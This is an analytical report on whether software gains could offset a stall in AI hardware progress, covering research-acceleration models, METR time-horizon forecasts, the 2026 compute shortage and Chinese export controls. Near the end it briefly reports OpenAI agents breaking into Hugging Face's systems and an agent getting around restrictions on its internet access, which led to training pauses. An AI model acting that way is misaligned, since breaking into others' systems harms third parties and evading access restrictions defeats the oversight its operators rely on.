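Whether better software can replace better chips matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, has argued that limited compute need not prevent a software-driven acceleration, in which better AI systems find better methods and so speed up their own improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, sets out how this could happen on the chips that developers already have.

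The number of AI researchers that a developer can run is roughly:

AI researchers = algorithmic efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute per researcher

If software becomes three times as efficient, the same chips can run three times as many researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts in this work at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

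More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and progress accelerates. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

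The need for experiments might well limit a software-driven acceleration, which adds researchers but no chips. Those who think this limit can be overcome point out that researchers can choose and design experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, AI researchers might raise x. If they learned to extrapolate from runs a tenth as large as before, they could do ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Researchers already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions.

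On the other hand, small experiments may mislead developers. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs looked modest in small runs, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers may not recognise a method whose advantage grows with scale until they commit a lot of compute to it. Some methods might even look worse at first. However, Gundlach and colleagues also used tiny models to measure how fast the Transformer's advantage grows. Careful small experiments can therefore reveal some gains that depend on scale, at least for researchers who already know which designs to compare.

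More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm improves the frontier model and the experiments in the same proportion, so a developer still can't run more experiments at frontier scale. Time is another constraint, since a large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Some models of automated research omit this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour and explicitly sets aside shortages of compute for training and experiments.

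### AI systems as researchers in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of research work at the companies that build them. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed about 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision early in the year, and 26% in August. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code at OpenAI rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

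These figures measure activity, and it is harder to tell how much faster the research itself went. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI was already improving itself fast enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In past data, multiplying training compute by 2.7 added about 6.5 points, so each extra point takes roughly a sixth more effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as research effort, as they assumed, a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

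The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's staff said in the spring of 2026 that its models made them about four times as productive. The company's best public model had risen 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was probably close to nothing, so the productivity gain comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give only 2 to 4% per point.

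The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is assumed here to be threefold a year. If Ho's later estimate of tenfold is right and research effort has still grown only threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher. Running coding models also takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments.

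An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents doing research run out of good ideas sooner than people do. METR had agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. People who had worked on the problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, so it is a weak basis for a general rule. However, it matches other evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which AI systems beat people at well-defined optimisation problems but often fail at complex debugging.

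Such uneven ability would limit how far AI could speed up the whole process. If training consists of two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that keeps its chips 50% busy can at most double its output by keeping them fully busy.

Offsetting a stall would take much less than an intelligence explosion, but it would still be difficult. In the earlier calculation, a stall slows algorithmic progress to 2.4-fold a year, and software would need to improve 4.2-fold a year to replace the missing progress in chips. If experiment compute grew 2.1-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 16-fold. Anthropic's employees believe AI made each person four times as productive in the 14 months to April 2026. If they are right and staff numbers triple each year, research labour grew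 roughly tenfold a year. The METR survey's figures imply growth of four- to fivefold a year. AI would therefore have to raise productivity faster than even the optimistic reports suggest, in every year of the stall. Even that would not be enough if experiments and labour are strong complements.

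## How long a compute slowdown would delay more capable agents

If software cannot fully make up for a stall in hardware, more capable agents will arrive later. The length of the delay depends mainly on how fast developers are still raising their budgets. In Whitfill and colleagues' model for forecasting time horizons, a stall would delay the next big milestone by about four months if budgets kept growing several-fold a year, and by about seven years if they hardly grew.

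### From compute to time horizon

The model makes an agent's time horizon depend on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a function whose shape is unknown at first. A second equation describes how algorithmic efficiency improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast efficiency rises, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments speeds up progress. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. Economists use the same equation to describe research in general.

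Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. Suppose experiment compute grows steadily. If A^β grows faster than E^λ, the ratio falls and progress slows. If A^β grows more slowly, progress speeds up. Efficiency therefore settles at a steady rate of growth:

growth in A = (λ ÷ β) × growth in E

These are logarithmic growth rates, so fourfold growth counts as twice as fast as twofold growth. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. At that value, ten times the experiment compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient.

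The last step uses the historical trends. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. If developers split their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, effective compute also grew at a constant rate. Time horizons could then grow at a constant rate only if F was a power law, meaning that ten times the effective compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. With γ as the exponent of that power law, the equations combine into:

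growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute

Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth in compute halves the growth in time horizons. The estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute, spread over experiments and training, makes the time horizon nearly eight times as long. For their forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues use the ratio of past growth in time horizons to past growth in compute at OpenAI, which is close to 1, instead of multiplying these estimates together.

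Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. In their model, adding human or AI researchers therefore doesn't speed up progress, which rules out a software-driven acceleration. They acknowledge this and say their forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins.

The historical trends are also weak evidence of cause and effect. OpenAI's staff grew over these years too, and any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have a constant ratio of growth rates, even if neither affects the other.

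### A test on two families of models

To get better evidence, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. This holds A fixed, so differences in time horizon within a family should come from training compute alone. If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should produce a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

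The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because the ratio of training data to model size varied between models. Meta, for example, trained all its Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have trained a model to predict text equally well, and the R² rose to 0.949.

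The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but two families are a small sample, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive. The test also covers only the direct effect of training compute, which in the model accounts for about 51% of the growth in time horizons when λ ÷ β is 0.95. Algorithmic progress accounts for the rest, and comparing models built with the same methods can't show whether a developer with fewer experiments would find better methods more slowly.

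### The published delays

The forecasts use OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and assume that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute keeps to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. At 50% success, the slowdown delays agents with a one-week time horizon by two years and agents with a one-month horizon by four years, from 2029 to 2033. It delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by seven years.

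A compute slowdown delays harder milestones more because agents reach the easier ones before it begins. Once compute slows, each doubling of the time horizon takes longer than it otherwise would, and these delays add up. The 80% time horizon lags behind the 50% one, so more of the doublings it needs to reach a given length fall in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if labour also contributes to research, giving it two-thirds of the weight in producing new methods. Halving the growth in compute still cut the growth in time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model, because OpenAI's staff had grown about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than compute.

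This check counts only people as research labour. If AI tools make research labour grow four- to fivefold a year, as METR's survey of technical workers implied, and compute was growing fivefold before the slowdown, the same equation gives a cut of only about a third. The result also assumes labour can partly replace experiments, which is uncertain.

Another check allowed for diminishing returns, with each further increase in compute adding less to the time horizon. This lengthened the delays, pushing the one-week milestone back by seven years instead of two. The curve fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972, but it has an extra parameter, which can only improve a fit. Only a few large models show the levelling off, so a seven-year delay is possible, but the evidence is too limited to forecast it.

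### Applying the model to a stall

In a stall, compute grows more slowly, and in the model time horizons slow in proportion:

new horizon growth ÷ old horizon growth = log(new compute growth) ÷ log(old compute growth)

The developer in the earlier example increases its compute fivefold a year, while its spending grows about 3.6-fold. If hardware progress stalls and spending keeps growing at that rate, compute grows only 3.6-fold a year. The logarithm of 3.6 is about 79% of the logarithm of 5, so time horizons grow at 79% of their former rate.

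A hardware stall has a much larger effect when spending grows slowly. If budgets grow only 1.2-fold a year, the 1.4-fold gain from better chips makes up about 65% of the growth in compute, and a stall removes that entire gain.

The more doublings away a milestone is, the longer a compute slowdown delays it. In the model, the time horizon doubles every four months if compute grows fivefold a year, and every eight months if compute grows 2.2-fold. Going from a time horizon of 12 hours to one month of work, or 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings, which is about 15 months at the faster rate and 30 months at the slower one.

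The table applies the same calculation to different combinations of spending and chip progress. It assumes that fivefold growth in compute produces a four-month doubling.

| Growth in spending per year | Chips | Growth in compute per year | Doubling time | From 12 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 3.6 | improving | × 5 | 4 months | 15 months |
| × 3.6 | stalled | × 3.6 | 5.1 months | 19 months |
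| × 1.2 | improving | × 1.7 | 12 months | 3.9 years |
| × 1.2 | stalled | × 1.2 | 35 months | 11 years |
| none | improving | × 1.4 | 19 months | 6 years |
| none | stalled | none | no growth | never |

With fast-growing budgets, the stall adds about one month to every doubling. The "never" in the last row follows from the assumption that only compute matters. It is too pessimistic, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips would still find some improvements.

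The slowdown would also take time to appear, because developers would keep benefiting from methods they had already found or were close to finding. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months and leave out the transition. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a forum post about the limits of compute growth, guessed with low confidence that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its old rate, even if companies stopped adding chips and staff. If the commenter is right, a stall with fast-growing budgets would at first affect only training compute, and the one-month milestone would take about 17 months instead of 19.

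### How fast time horizons have grown

The table's four-month doubling is faster than the trend on which the model rests. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's measurements for some well-known models, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists them, show how much faster recent growth has been:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
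|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

If the time horizon had doubled every seven months, going from 3 hours to 12 would have taken 14 months, but it took six. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024 and 210 before that.

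In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. Most of the results fell within the old margins of error, but the trend through them was steeper. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

Forecasters who knew the data well were also surprised. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

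If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, this acceleration is hard to explain unless compute accelerated too. One possible explanation is that developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, argues that this would produce a one-time gain, which would end once reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. In total, the gain would move the older trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

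If so, the older doubling time of seven months is the better baseline. Going from 12-hour tasks to one-month tasks would then take 27 months with improving chips and 34 months in a stall, so the delay would be seven months instead of four.

### The limits of METR's measurements

These calculations start from a time horizon of 12 hours, but METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would take 20 months to reach one month of work from 5 hours, but only 5 months from 66 hours. The uncertainty about agents' time horizon in early 2026 therefore affects the timing more than a hardware stall would if budgets kept growing fast.

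The interval is wide because the agent could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimates a time horizon from the task length at which an agent goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, so it needs enough tasks on both sides of that point. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would need. Lee quotes David Rein of METR describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

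The human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. METR (2026) notes that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hired, and that averaging their times differently would raise the estimates by about 25%. It also left out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much this matters. Counting failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people,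 it would have underestimated the length of those tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

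Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell within this easy range, so the model of Whitfill and colleagues may overstate how much compute contributed in those years. The growth since o1 took place above 30 minutes, so it doesn't raise the same concern.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

An agent with a one-month time horizon on METR's tasks may not be able to do a month of ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. A computer can score every task, none requires working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. He also criticises the sample of human testers as small and biased. These are good reasons to distrust the time horizon in hours, but weaker reasons to distrust a comparison of how fast it grows with and without a stall, as long as the tasks stay the same kind.

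In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but agents did worse where success was harder to check. Models also designed new evaluations for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

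The gap also appears inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, agents could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

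If 16 minutes is the right starting point, an agent that can do a month of research work 80% of the time is more than nine doublings away. A stall that adds a month to each doubling would delay that agent by about ten months, even if budgets grow quickly.

It is less clear whether real-world progress is slower or only starts from a lower level. Naam finds that the 80% time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's older trend. But the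 task lengths are OpenAI's estimates, and the mix of tasks researchers gave agents may have changed.

### Did compute cause the recent acceleration?

The best test of the model so far is METR's 11-week study of how AI affected research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

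That would contradict the model if research compute had also kept growing at its old rate, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it grew faster. When AI helps researchers devise and write more experiments, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips to run them. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below half once the growth in research compute is included. He assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

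Outsiders can't settle this dispute yet. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The effect of a stall depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI labour and how much from extra compute. If AI labour caused all of it and needed no extra compute, a stall that cut compute-driven growth by 21%, as in the earlier example, would cut total growth by only 11%, because nearly half of that growth would not depend on compute. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic had to buy more chips to achieve much of the acceleration, and a stall would make it more expensive to continue. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress, but it was observing a company whose compute budget was growing rapidly.

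### Forecasts of a slowdown after 2027

Some forecasters expect AI progress to slow even without a hardware stall. Nesov estimates that the compute of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. A system the size of OpenAI's 2026 site in Abilene, Texas, costs $22 billion to $28 billion. If the trend continued, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure just about plausible, but thinks nobody could pay the second unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

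Once funding stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase that Nesov projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

A stall would make this worse in two ways. First, developers would reach the spending limit sooner, because they could increase compute only by spending more. Starting from $25 billion in 2026, a developer that wanted 3.55-fold annual growth in compute would need a $140 billion system after about 16 months instead of two years. Second, once spending reached its limit, compute would stop growing.

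Other participants in the discussion thought Nesov's slowdown was too severe. One expected chip production to keep rising, so compute would still grow about 1.56-fold a year. The commenter who expected algorithmic progress to adjust slowly thought a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032. He also pointed out that falling profit margins at Nvidia could make data centres 30 to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

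Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning could make up the difference. In one experiment, models trained this way did better than the original model when each had a few attempts at a problem, but worse when each had many, sometimes as many as 400. The training might only make models more reliable at what they could already do. Text for pre-training was also running out. The growth in time horizons in 2026 makes this pessimism about reinforcement learning look less justified, though most of that growth was on tasks that a computer can check, where this training works best.

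Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards because he thinks reinforcement learning is running out of easy gains. He thinks developers could still increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matches the compute used for pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. On this view, strong progress in 2026 is not evidence against a later slowdown, but continued four-month doublings through 2027 and 2028 would be.

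Many forecasters instead came to expect faster progress after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who both expect very rapid progress soon. thezvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If these forecasts are right, a hardware stall around 2030 would come too late to delay agents from reaching a one-month time horizon. They would reach it by mid-2027 if their time horizon kept doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

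## Whether the largest developers are limited by compute

No developer has yet faced a price-performance stall, but two groups have run short of compute for other reasons. In 2026, American developers couldn't get enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to use their agents. Chinese developers have had trouble getting the best chips since 2022, when the United States began to restrict their sale. Both groups kept releasing better agents. This is only limited reassurance about a stall, because the American developers could still buy more and better chips each year, and the Chinese developers could learn from the American ones.

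### The shortage of 2026

Agents drove much of the new demand. OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. At that pace, use would grow about sevenfold in a year. OpenAI's computing power had been growing only about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The comparison is rough, since the API is only part of OpenAI's business and better software gets more tokens out of the same chips.

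Anthropic had more trouble keeping up with demand. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and from mid-February its service kept failing. Over the 90 days to 8 April, its API worked 98.95% of the time, so it was down for about 23 hours. Software companies usually promise 99.99%, which would have allowed 13 minutes. David Hsu, who founded the software company Retool, thought Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model for his company's agent but switched to an OpenAI model because of the outages.

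Anthropic could not simply order more chips when demand jumped, because it buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It had to plan for early 2026 by early 2025 at the latest. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, a fourteenth of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Buying too much is also a risk, since unused capacity reduces profits, while too little sends customers to a rival, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

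In a stall, developers could buy as many chips as they could pay for, so there would be no reason for more outages than usual. But new agents would cost customers more than they had come to expect.

### What developers cut first

In the spring, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its app for generating videos, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" about what not to pursue.

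Agents gained priority over video, but the people who used agents most heavily lost some of their access. Many of them paid a fixed monthly price. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* says that ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much but brings in no more subscription revenue. In late March, Anthropic began limiting how many tokens users could consume between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. One customer who hadn't reached the limit of the coding agent Claude Code in weeks then reached it in about 45 minutes.

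The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes similar changes at other companies. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant Copilot in April. Windsurf, another coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas. OpenAI began charging business customers of Codex by the token instead of by the message, and added a $100 subscription for long coding sessions. Anthropic also temporarily offered double usage outside peak hours. Moving work to those hours is a cheap way to relieve a shortage because it uses chips that would otherwise be idle, and an agent can often do a long task overnight.

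Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed in October, gives a better idea of what the company protected. Tom's Hardware estimated the last row of this table from the filing:

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | × 14 |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | × 3.8 |
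| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | × 2.3 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | × 4.9 |

While customers were running into limits, Anthropic's spending on compute for research and internal use grew about twice as fast as its spending on compute to serve them. Anthropic says all its work shares a single pool of compute, so it could presumably have moved more to customers. Doubling the amount for customers would have taken about 40% of what went to research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute, but judging by these figures, the shortage seems to have limited its sales more than its research.

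The shortage also made each chip more profitable. Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the increase came from more efficient models, but Tom's Hardware notes that a lack of supply also held down the cost of serving customers.

### Renting chips from a rival

In late March, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk to negotiate for computing power, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Musk had publicly criticised Anthropic, and his company xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok, a competitor to Claude. In May, the two companies announced a lease of more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic had also asked Meta for chips, but Meta decided not to provide any for now.

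The lease covered all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about as much computing power as 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone could have increased that by up to 30%. The arrangement then grew. In its prospectus, Anthropic put it at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

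The original lease moved existing chips from a developer with less use for them to one with more. There was a lot of compute to move, because OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other uses, such as social media recommendation systems. A large developer can therefore get through a shortage by outbidding other users. It could still do so in a stall, but this would not make calculations any cheaper.

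By the end of November, it was unclear whether Anthropic still needed all this capacity. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew a lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, according to Sen. Anthropic's executives had told analysts that the SpaceX agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027, but Musk said they had told him they would probably want much more, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*. Anthropic could let these older chips go and still be short of compute if better ones were about to arrive.

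Customers still ran into usage limits. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which the analyst Nick Patience published, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. These figures include limits set by customers' plans, which companies can reach even when chips are plentiful, so the difference between Claude and its rivals is stronger evidence of a shortage than the 62%.

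### Disputes inside Google

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but its researchers still competed for it. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process for allocating compute to favour projects he thinks are important. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

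Much of Google's compute isn't available to its researchers. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Google even rents chips from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month. The more outside customers will pay for a chip, the more revenue Google gives up by keeping it for research.

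If Hassabis's complaint is typical, developers short of compute give less of it to projects whose results are years away. This would matter more in a stall, because developers would depend more on new methods to make progress. To protect its current products and next model, a company could cut experiments that might have led to better methods a few years later. Outsiders would find this loss hard to notice, because no one would know what those experiments would have found.

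### Better agents during the shortage

The shortage did not visibly slow the release of better agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and had replaced it with Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5 by September. It also released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from another line of models. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as before, and compute was short for almost exactly the same months.

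A developer whose demand for compute exceeds its supply can still improve its models as long as the supply grows. Anthropic's spending on compute was nearly four times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and most of the increase went to research and internal use. Some of the increase paid for higher rents, so compute grew less than spending, but it still grew a lot. Anthropic's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Its research might also have gone faster with more chips.

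OpenAI paused some training in 2026 because it wanted better safeguards, not because it lacked chips. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning that summer, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused more training in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. If these pauses delay later agents, the delay shouldn't count as evidence of a compute limit.

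### Chinese developers under export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain levels of performance. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips to comply with the rules. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections to other chips, and the United States banned its sale to China after a year. Its successor, the H20, has only about 15% of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, but it has more memory and reads from it about a fifth faster. The H20 is therefore poor for training but fairly good for running agents, which depends more on memory.

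Chinese developers also found ways around the controls. Some used smuggled chips or remotely rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Others used distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The technology writer Michael Parekh describes in his newsletter how, by November 2026, the United States was trying to close all these routes. It had just introduced rules against remote access to advanced chips in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis expected sellers to redirect some of these chips to the United States, so the controls on China might ease the American shortage.

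Leaders at Chinese companies have said that compute limits them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the bans on advanced chips. Bloomberg reported that in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team said that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote vast amounts of compute to research. If that is accurate, Alibaba was dividing its compute in the opposite way to Anthropic, and a shortage would do more damage to its future models.

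Chinese developers have responded by getting more out of each chip. DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi K2.5 use a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token. For Kimi K2.5, this cuts the arithmetic to about a thirtieth of what it would be if all the parameters were active. DeepSeek also did much of its training with 8-bit numbers and found a way to compress the KV cache. To make up for some of the H800's slow connections, it wrote software that sends data between chips while they are calculating.

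These methods made DeepSeek's training very cheap. The figures for R1-Zero in Khatri and colleagues' paper imply that pre-training took about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train in the year DeepSeek released R1-Zero. The two models differ in capability, and the $5.3 million excludes DeepSeek's experiments and later training, so the true difference in efficiency is much smaller than the hundredfold difference in cost.

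DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can use them too, and on more chips. Efficiency can therefore keep Chinese developers competitive without giving them a lasting advantage. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were not too far behind the leading models in quality. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which is further evidence that Chinese models were good enough to be the basis for a serious coding agent. But Cursor added a lot of its own training, so Composer's results don't show how well Kimi would have done on long tasks without it.

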